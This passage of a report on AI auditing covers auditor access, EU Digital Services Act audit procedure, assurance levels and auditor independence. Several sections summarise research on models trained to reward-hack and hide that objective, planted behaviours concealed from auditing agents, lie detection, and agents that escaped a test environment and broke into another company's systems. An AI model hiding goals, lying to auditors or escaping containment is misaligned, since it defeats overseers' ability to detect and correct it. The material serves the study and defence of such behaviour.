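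In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest and false responses. An auditor who saw only the predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the internal layers, first partial and then full, raised the average to roughly 0.7. Black-box results therefore show how the system behaves in practice only if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else.

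The last task was to detect lies by four language models. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the auditor scored 0.92 on average, slightly more than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But even with full access and the most data, the score fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on new kinds of lie. For one kind, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the detector had learned features specific to the lies it was trained on.

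The first two tasks used toy models with five input variables, so the exact figures will not apply to commercial products, but the pattern is plausible. A regulator should decide what the auditor needs to find out before deciding how much access the company must give.

### The search for a concealed objective

The best-known test of inside access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it.

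Three of the teams uncovered the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not. One method in this experiment was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to conceal something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Another was to drop the chat format and let the model continue plain text.

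The result supports deeper access, but it comes from one model and four teams, only one of which worked without that access. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Repeating the experiment requires new auditors, because people who know the answer cannot take part again.

### Auditing by AI agents

Researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an agent that investigated the same model using chat, a search tool for the training data and tools for reading the model's internal values. The agent found the objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses, but the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The data search and the tools for reading internal values were key to its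 success. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agent, which may have inflated the figures.

*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them also connected with Anthropic, made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained the models not to confess. An agent then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess counted as success.

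With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools for reading or altering internal values did worse. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, but one meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. With that tool, the models reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated them. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

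The experiment by Marks and colleagues tested something different, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the right evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the agent was examining a model that faked solutions to programming problems. A tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better agent might get more out of the same access. The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues call black-box also require control over the format of the conversation, which a user of an ordinary chat window does not have.

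These success rates are weak evidence of how well audits would work on ordinary products. The agents searched on the premise that there was something to find, and every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour. An auditor of a real product can't assume there is a problem, and the decoys used by Taylor and colleagues show how damaging false alarms can be. Researchers also planted each behaviour by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a bias learned from ten years of recruiting decisions.

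With the ranking tool, the auditor already knows which faults to look for, and the tool probably has no secret objective. She needs to measure how often the faults occur and whom they affect. Another of Anthropic's agents does something closer to this. It builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Such an agent could write thousands of realistic applications for a paired test. A person would still have to check a sample, since the agent failed mainly on subtle or rare behaviours.

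### Why companies resist

Some of the reasons companies have for keeping auditors out are good, including the need to protect trade secrets. Even partial access can reveal these secrets, because an outsider who sees a model's output probabilities can work out some dimensions of its architecture. Training data and the methods for selecting it are also valuable to competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

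Security is a more serious concern for the most capable models. Auditors may need a version without safeguards to find out the worst the model can do, and that version would be just as useful to a criminal. The auditors' list of weaknesses would also be dangerous if it leaked. For the ranking tool, the main problem is personal data. Ten years of applications contain addresses, illnesses and reasons for leaving jobs, and the applicants never agreed to show them to an auditor.

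Companies can also use these arguments to avoid scrutiny. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which asserted while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. They add that developers regularly hire researchers from one another, so departing employees may be a greater threat to secrets than auditors bound by contract. This is a reasonable response to concerns about leaked know-how, but it doesn't address the risk that the model itself could be stolen.

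### Letting auditors in safely

The simplest safeguard is for auditors to work at the company's offices, on its devices, and take nothing away. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In company mergers, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest both on-site audits and clean teams for AI, along with splitting an audit so that no auditor sees everything.

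On-site work makes it easier for a company to watch auditors and limit what they do. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A more ambitious form of on-site work is to embed evaluators, who stay longer and have access similar to an employee's.

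Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their tests on the model while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one variant, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then sends the tests to the company to run on the real ones. This would suit the ranking tool well, because the auditor could develop her analysis on invented applications and receive only totals for the real ones, without reading anyone's medical history. She would have to trust the company to run the tests faithfully, or send someone to watch. Some combinations of results could also let an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, so the parties need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

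Secure enclaves reduce the need for trust between a company and its auditor. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing what happens. The company puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The company never learns the questions, so it cannot train the next version on them. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

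A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The software company could publish a digital seal of its model and later prove, without disclosing the model, that the sealed version gave the woman ranked 21st her score. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. A small scoring model would be a more realistic candidate than a large language model.

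Even an efficient proof would cover only a statement someone had formulated in advance. It could establish that the model computed a score correctly, but not that the score was fair, and it would not help an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

Charnock and colleagues think that these measures, together with confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, can probably keep the risks manageable. Because companies often submit to outside assessments voluntarily, they also think the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. But most of those assessments gave outsiders little access, and a company that readily accepts a week of queries may still refuse to give access to its training data. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors can. Auditors of very large platforms have a legal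 right to access relevant data and premises, but the auditor of the ranking tool has only the access that her contract with the software company allows.

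## How an audit is run, and how long its result holds

Auditors of very large platforms must follow the procedure in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436, in force since February 2024. The Regulation covers the audit from the choice of auditor to the layout of the report, and the Digital Services Act sets most of the deadlines. Neither applies to the ranking tool, but anyone auditing it would face most of the same choices.

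Suppose a video platform popular with teenagers uses software to estimate its users' ages and hides adult videos from anyone who seems to be under 18. The Act requires the platform to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and once a year an auditor has to decide whether it does.

| Step | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Check the auditor's independence and expertise | Platform | Before selecting the auditor |
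| Sign a written agreement | Platform and auditor | During preparation |
| Hand over controls, measurements and benchmarks | Platform | Before any audit work |
| Analyse the risks and plan the tests | Auditor | Before any audit work, with later updates |
| Complete the report | Auditor | In a first audit, within a year of the start of the audited period |
| Send the report to the regulators | Platform | Without undue delay |
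| Adopt an implementation report | Platform | Within one month of receiving recommendations |
| Publish the reports | Platform | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

### Before the tests begin

The platform must first check that the auditor is independent, competent and bound by professional ethics. It may hire several firms for one audit. Each firm must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly, so an accounting firm can bring in specialists in age estimation.

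The platform and the auditor then sign an agreement that lists every obligation to be audited, the timetable, each firm's responsibilities, the procedure for requesting data and a way to settle disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to the report and discloses any later changes to it, so a reader of the full report can see whether the two sides dropped an obligation partway through.

Before the auditor starts work, the platform must describe its internal controls, the measures it uses to comply. It must also hand over all its past and present measurements, explain how its algorithms interact, and disclose the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The video platform's benchmark might be that its software mistakes at most 5% of minors for adults.

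The auditor must base the audit criteria on these benchmarks. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor wants to criticise the benchmark itself, the Regulation's recitals (its explanatory introduction) direct the auditor to conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. A platform that tolerates 5% could therefore pass alongside a competitor that tolerates 1%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of advanced AI companies to be free to define their own metrics and pass marks, so that they do more than confirm the company's chosen approach.

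The Commission's approach has advantages, since the platform knows its own software best and publication exposes a lax benchmark to criticism. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first round of reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024. The benchmarks also don't decide the whole audit, because the auditor must separately judge whether the platform's measures against systemic risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Still, a company should not set most of the standards it is audited against. An auditor who doubts the 5% benchmark could at least report whether the platform would also have met 1%.

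### Reasonable and limited assurance

The Regulation requires reasonable assurance, the higher of two common levels, which allows the auditor to state whether the platform complied. For limited assurance, the lower level, the auditor does less work, often mainly asking questions and checking whether the figures are plausible. The auditor can then conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a breach, which may be because they checked so little.

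The difference is easy to miss in a summary. One auditor of the ranking tool might write "the tool does not lower scores for career gaps by more than one point", and another "we found no sign that the tool penalises career gaps". The second finding sounds more favourable, but that auditor may have done no more than a week of interviews.

At the lowest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, which they describe as limited assurance, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. Their example is a three-week evaluation that finds "no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditors might reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the first kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. They acknowledge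 that the first kind would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. It can still be good value where a mistake would do little harm, if the report prominently states the level of assurance.

### The arithmetic of audit risk

The law sets no percentage for reasonable assurance. To decide how much evidence is enough, the auditor has to analyse audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, for each obligation. The Regulation divides this risk into three parts. Inherent risk comes from the service, its users and the obligation itself, and is high for a video platform with many teenage users. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own controls fail to prevent or correct an error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor then misses an error that matters.

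Financial auditors often multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and estimates the inherent risk at 0.8 and the control risk at 0.5, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. In 100 comparable audits, an error would arise in 80 and get past the company's controls in 40. The auditor can miss at most five of those 40.

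The permitted detection risk determines how much the auditor has to test. Suppose she is checking the ranking tool's rule that a recruiter must review every rejection, and wants to catch the company if recruiters skip at least 5% of reviews. If she draws *n* rejections at random from a large log, she has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of seeing no skipped review. She needs 41 rejections to bring this chance below the permitted 12.5%. If the company had no working control, the control risk would be 1, the permitted detection risk would fall to 6.25%, and she would need 55 rejections. If the control were good enough to reduce the control risk to 0.1, she would need only ten.

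The Regulation also relies on the idea that strong controls justify less testing, but it contains no formula, and this one would not fit its definitions well. In financial auditing, all three factors concern the same event, a significant error in the accounts. In the Regulation, inherent risk concerns breaches of the law, while the other two factors concern "misstatements", meaning errors or omissions in what the platform gives the auditor. If a platform accurately describes an unlawful practice, there is a breach but no misstatement to detect.

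The risk estimates are also hard to justify for AI. Accountants have decades of experience of which companies and accounts tend to contain errors, but nobody has a comparable record for age-estimation software or chatbots. If the auditor of the ranking tool put the inherent risk at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the permitted detection risk would rise to 33% and a sample of 22 rejections would be enough. An auditor short of time could choose an estimate that makes the sample small enough to finish, and a reader would struggle to prove her wrong. The control risk can also change suddenly, because a single update can make a control useless.

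The auditor and the company's controls may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the video platform and the auditor both check the age software against the birth dates that users enter. Teenagers who lied about their age will fool both, so the auditor is most likely to miss the errors that the platform missed. The multiplication is valid only if the detection risk is the chance of missing an error that has already got past the controls, and here that chance may be close to 100%.

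Auditors can avoid false precision by rating each risk as high, medium or low, but these labels may hide the same guesses. Giving a range would be more honest, because it shows readers which assumption to question. For example, an auditor could report that her sample is large enough for any inherent risk up to 0.8.

### Testing algorithms and drawing samples

Auditors need to test actual compliance only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test necessary. Doubts may arise from the auditor's own scepticism, from events during the audit such as a crisis, or from outside evidence such as a report by the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit.

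For algorithmic systems, the recitals go further and state that audit methods "should include tests", such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, scraping the live service or attacking it deliberately. But recitals only help to interpret an EU law and cannot create a duty that its articles do not contain. An auditor with no doubts may therefore still rely on documents and logs.

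For chat functions and other applications built on large language models, the auditor should first assess the platform's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. This saves effort, but the auditor may not notice that a thorough control measures the wrong thing. For example, a chatbot team could check every answer for banned words but never check whether long conversations encourage self-harm.

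An auditor examining how a platform protects minors should find out how minors use the service, whether the platform checks ages, whether the checks work and how the platform monitors those checks. The auditor of the video platform could test the age-check software on volunteers whose ages she has verified. If it misclassifies 5% of 1,000 minors as adults, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points, so she cannot tell whether the platform meets its 5% benchmark or misses it by a point. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,825 minors. If only 100 of them were 17-year-olds, the margin for that age group would still be more than four points.

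The Regulation requires the auditor to justify the size of the sample and how she drew it, and the platform may not interfere. The sample must represent the whole audited period, and the auditor should take account of personalisation, changes to the service and groups such as minors. When a platform shows different things to different groups of users, the recitals suggest sampling from each group or stating the margin of error and why it is acceptable.

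The timing of the sample also matters. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish posts sampled before the platform's moderation, which show what people upload, from posts sampled afterwards, which show what users see. Unlike most outside researchers, an auditor with a right to the platform's data could draw both samples and compare them. If 4% of uploads and 1% of visible posts were illegal, moderation would be removing about three-quarters of the illegal material.

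### From separate conclusions to a public report

The auditor's conclusion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the platform broke a rule for only part of the period, the report has to record this.

These conclusions determine the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations, and a single negative one makes that opinion negative. A platform that published one report late therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails half its obligations. The rule prevents a platform from making up for poor protection of minors with good paperwork, but it also makes the overall opinions of very little use for comparing platforms.

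An auditor who cannot reach any conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why, in a statement that auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. The Regulation is unclear about how a disclaimer affects the overall opinion. On a literal reading, an audit with one disclaimer and otherwise positive conclusions fits none of the three categories, because a positive opinion requires a positive conclusion on every obligation. If the auditor had added a comment on some unrelated obligation, the same audit would count as positive with comments.

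An auditor whose opinion is not positive must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The adopted text of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union (2022), gives the platform one month to respond with an implementation report. The platform may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any other steps it has taken to correct the breach. It must then publish the audit report and the implementation report with its risk assessment. It may remove confidential information, or details that would endanger security or users, but the regulators receive the full versions and the reasons for each cut.

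The audit report that X (2025) published covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In its September implementation report, X (2025) dated the audit report 1 September. If X received it that day, it had until 1 December to publish it, so the public might have waited 15 months to read about a breach from the first week of the period.

Newly designated services have even more time. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. The first audited period starts four months after a company receives notice of its designation, and the auditor has a year from that start date to finish the report. The first audit report on ChatGPT may therefore not exist until about December 2027, and OpenAI will probably have replaced ChatGPT's underlying models several times by then.

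The European Commission expected the published reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". The common template helps, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) still describes the documents as lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library with an AI assistant that takes questions and retrieves passages with page references.

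### An internal audit before launch

A yearly audit of a live service comes too late to stop a harmful product from launching. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit procedure for use during development. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance.

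One example is an invented company that wants smile-detection software to trigger the camera in a photo booth. In the scoping stage, the auditors review the intended use and assess its social impact in writing. They then map who is responsible for what, interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a systematic list of ways the product could go wrong. They find that the booth may exclude autistic people and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for photographs.

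Next, the auditors collect the design documents, the model card and a datasheet describing the training data. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so. In this example, they find that nearly 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, which gives them a reason to test the software on older faces. After testing, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and plan what to change. The company may also abandon the product.

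| | Delegated Regulation 2024/436 | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Outside organisation | The company's own staff |
| Timing | Yearly, on a live service | During development, before launch |
| Criteria | Legal obligations, interpreted through the platform's benchmarks | The company's ethical principles |
| Result | Public report with a formal opinion | Internal report that informs the decision to launch |

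In both procedures, the audited organization's own standards shape the criteria. Raji and colleagues concede that critics find such principles vague, but regard them as a usable guide until better standards exist. Their procedure also needs the company's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an attempt to examine the platform from outside with only part of its code. The attempt produced a list of points where the auditors could get no further but an internal auditor could have asked an engineer.

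The two kinds of audit work best together. If the ranking tool's developers had recorded before launch why they kept a variable for career gaps, an outside auditor could later check that reasoning against the tool's results. Without that record, the auditor would have to reconstruct the decision by interviewing people who may have left.

### When a finding goes out of date

A test of the ranking tool on 10 March shows how it behaved that day. Such a point-in-time finding may still be correct years later, but the software company might have retrained the model in April. An unchanged model can also have new effects. If an employer starts advertising to people returning from parental leave, an old penalty for career gaps will hurt many more applicants.

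The Regulation partly deals with this by making each audited period begin where the last one ended, so no months go unaudited. That works well for records, since an auditor can examine a year of complaints at once. But she cannot test last September's algorithm unless the platform kept a working copy. Otherwise, her tests in May are only indirect evidence of how the service behaved in September.

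Brundage and colleagues propose that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever can change from day to day.

Event-triggered reviews need a definition of the event. According to the Regulation's recitals, some cases may need more than one audit a year, but the recitals do not specify which. A platform must assess the risks before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them, and the next audit checks whether it did. The Regulation does not require an additional audit when a platform introduces such a function. High-risk systems under the AI Act, by contrast, need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

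Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreement on how much an AI system must change before auditors should examine it again. A fixed threshold is also easy to get around, even by accident. Suppose an update to the ranking tool triggers a review if it widens the score gap for career breaks by two points, and each monthly update widens it by half a point. After eight months the gap has grown by four points without a review. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, as well as with last month's.

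With continuous monitoring, a program could score the same 500 pairs of applications every night and alert the auditor when the gap exceeds a limit. This catches sudden changes quickly. But if each nightly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor will get about 18 false alarms a year and may start to ignore the alerts. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but miss smaller changes. The program also measures only what someone thought of in advance. Monitoring can show when an audit has gone out of date, but someone still has to carry out the next one.

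### Expiry conditions

An audit report can state when its conclusion stops applying. For the ranking tool, the auditor might write that the conclusion covers version 4.2 with its standard settings, for office jobs, until 31 December or the date the company retrains the model, whichever comes first. An employer hiring nurses in January would know that the report does not cover its case.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that a certificate lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. AI companies change their products much more often, so a strict version of this rule could leave almost nothing certified.

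If every update cancelled an AI system's certificate, a company that discovered a security hole might put off fixing it until the next audit. A sensible rule would let the company make urgent repairs at once, mark the certificate as under review, and give the auditor a few weeks to retest whatever the repair affected. The company should have to report the change, since customers are unlikely to notice it.

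### Matching the audited version to the one in use

These conditions help only if someone can tell which version of the model is running. For a model stored in a file, the company can compute a hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the file. The auditor puts the hash in her report, and the company logs the running model's hash next to every score. If the two hashes match, the model is the one she examined.

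Besides the model, the record has to cover the cut-off score, filters, written instructions to the model and connected databases, because changing any of them can alter who reaches the top twenty. The auditor should compare the records with the live system at random times, since a company could copy an old hash into a new log.

If the software company rents access to another developer's language model, it has no model file to hash. Brundage and colleagues would use statistical signatures instead at their second assurance level. The auditor sends both versions the same questions many times and checks whether their answers follow the same pattern. A clear difference shows that something has changed, but similar answers do not prove that the versions are identical, because they might differ on questions the auditor did not ask.

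The Regulation treats any error in a test environment supplied by the platform as a misstatement, intentional or not. A platform that mistakenly gives the auditor last month's algorithm has therefore made a misstatement, just as if it had supplied a wrong figure. Even when the test version matches the live one exactly, the system may behave differently when someone is testing it.

Good version records would also help people outside the company. If the log identifies the version that scored the woman ranked 21st, her lawyer can ask whether an auditor ever examined that version.

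## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Companies choose and pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act and in most voluntary audits of AI. An auditor who finds that the ranking tool ranks people lower for career gaps has to report this to the company that pays her and will decide whether to hire her again next year. Financial auditing works the same way, and many of the remedies proposed for AI audits were developed in response to its scandals.

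### What a critical report costs the auditor

Few auditors would lie for a fee, but an auditor who wants to keep a client may choose a sample that suits the client, interpret an ambiguous rule in its favor, or soften a sentence in the report. She is more tempted to do so when she could lose more business and is less likely to be caught.

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of €20,000 a year from auditing the ranking tool and could keep the client for eight more years. If a negative conclusion raises her chance of losing the client immediately by 30 percentage points, it costs her 0.3 × 8 × €20,000 = €48,000 on average. If she writes a lenient report and there is a 2% chance that anyone finds out, the penalty would have to be €48,000 / 0.02 = €2.4 million to cancel out the gain. With a 20% chance of discovery, €240,000 would be enough.

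The calculation leaves out the auditor's conscience and her reputation. Reputation may not help much, because the people who benefit from a strict auditor, such as rejected applicants, don't hire her. A software company looking for an auditor might even prefer one known to be easy to please.

### Ways to loosen the tie

One remedy is to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited strictly. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. An auditor who had helped the software company reduce bias in the ranking tool would also be judging her own work.

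Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to please it, and an engineer who has just left it may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. The waiting period would shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

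Rotation limits how many years an auditor can keep a client. With two years left instead of eight, the expected loss in the example falls from €48,000 to €12,000. But each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch, and the auditee still picks the successor. A platform can also change auditors before it has to, as X has done, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it wanted a better auditor or a more lenient one.

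Random assignment goes further, because the auditee cannot reward an auditor by choosing it. It works best with pooled fees, which companies pay into a common fund that then pays the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes both for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Paying the fees would be voluntary, however, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or the law gave it a reason to join.

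Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into an "AI Assessment Fund", which their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. No single company could punish an auditor by withholding a fee, but auditors would still depend on the companies as a group. A public fund would be safer, and the Digital Services Act already contains a model for one. It lets the Commission charge very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for the cost of supervising them, and the EU could pay for the platforms' audits in the same way.

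Public auditors, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, have no clients to lose, but they may come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies, which is one reason it wants accredited private auditors to do the testing. The clearinghouse it proposes to accredit them would also be a federal body, so the same pressure could affect which auditors it chooses.

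### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

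The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit. Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after their audits and repeated the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

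Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so it was not merely the result of more honest firms working in the new one.

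Plants in the new system also reduced their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the others, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who selects, pays and checks them. It does not show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all three changes: random assignment, pooled fees and repeat measurements. A government that adopted only random assignment might get much less than the 80%.

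The result applies only partly to AI. A plant's emissions can be measured, the law sets a numerical limit for them, and a second team can repeat the measurement a few weeks later. An auditor of a video platform has to judge whether its measures to protect minors are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and no instrument can show that she was too lenient. If the audit's criteria or scope are too lenient, repeating her tests would only reproduce the problem. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only three or four firms are able to audit a very large platform, so assigning one at random would change little, particularly if all of them hoped to sell the platform other services.

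Plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could fine them or close them down. If nobody acts on an audit of the ranking tool, the tool may stay the same even when the report is honest.

Hiring tools come closest to the conditions in Gujarat because there are many of them, they do similar jobs, and a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratio from the same records. The suspiciously good ratios published in New York resemble Gujarat's pollution readings just below the limit, but the likely cause is different. New York employers probably withheld bad results, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported false ones. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent employers from withholding results unless they also had to file every report.

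### Three sets of rules

European law, the AI Office and the evaluators themselves have each tried to define an independent auditor.

| | Digital Services Act, Article 37(3) | AI Office's proposed scoring | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding law | Proposal, presented in July 2026 | Voluntary standard, December 2025 |
| Covers | Auditors of very large platforms | External evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Third-party evaluators of AI systems |
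| Independence | No conflicts of interest, with specific limits on other services, length of service and fees | A score that reflects the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence | No organisational or financial control by the provider, and disclosure of potential conflicts |
| Competence | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence | A score for subject knowledge and evaluation skills | Outside its three subjects, which are independence, access and transparency |
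| Who checks | The platform, before it selects the auditor | The AI Office | The evaluator, using a checklist |

Article 37(3) sets the most specific limits. The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and the fee may not depend on the result. The limits on services and on consecutive years also cover companies connected to the platform. The auditor must also follow a professional code or suitable standards.

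These limits would have prohibited some of what went wrong at Enron, but the words "related to the matters audited" mean that a large accounting firm could still earn far more from a platform's tax advice than from its audit. The general ban on conflicts of interest might cover such a case, but the platform is the first to judge whether it does. An auditor can also expect fees from the same client for up to ten years, which may make it reluctant to displease that client. The article sets no waiting period before an individual auditor can go to work for the platform.

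The AI Office has to judge whether providers comply with the AI Act, and it can rely on an outside evaluation only if the evaluator was competent and free from the provider's influence. It presented a proposal for assessing evaluators at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as developing at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and managerial independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

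A score can reflect degrees of independence that a yes-or-no rule misses, such as the difference between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a provider and one that gets 60%. But if the AI Office added up the scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence would tie with one that got 6 for each. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent expertise from making up for a serious conflict of interest.

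The European Commission selected 20 organisations for the workshop, partly for their experience in evaluating such models, and experts from 19 took part. They know the subject best, but some of them will probably want to be evaluators under the rules they discussed, so the AI Office should be careful with their advice on how much financial dependence is acceptable.

Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves. Its publisher, the AI Evaluator Forum, is a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, and evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report. Staff of METR, another non-profit evaluator, helped to write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR, Transluce and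 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were among the first to use it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. Continued funding is the most important of these conditions, because it would remove the loss in the €48,000 example. The letter does not settle where the money would come from.

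### Bak-Coleman's objections

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members are independent at all. According to his paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected with the effective altruism movement. He says these charities pay for evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that checked oil companies.

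Some people involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He published five objections to it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

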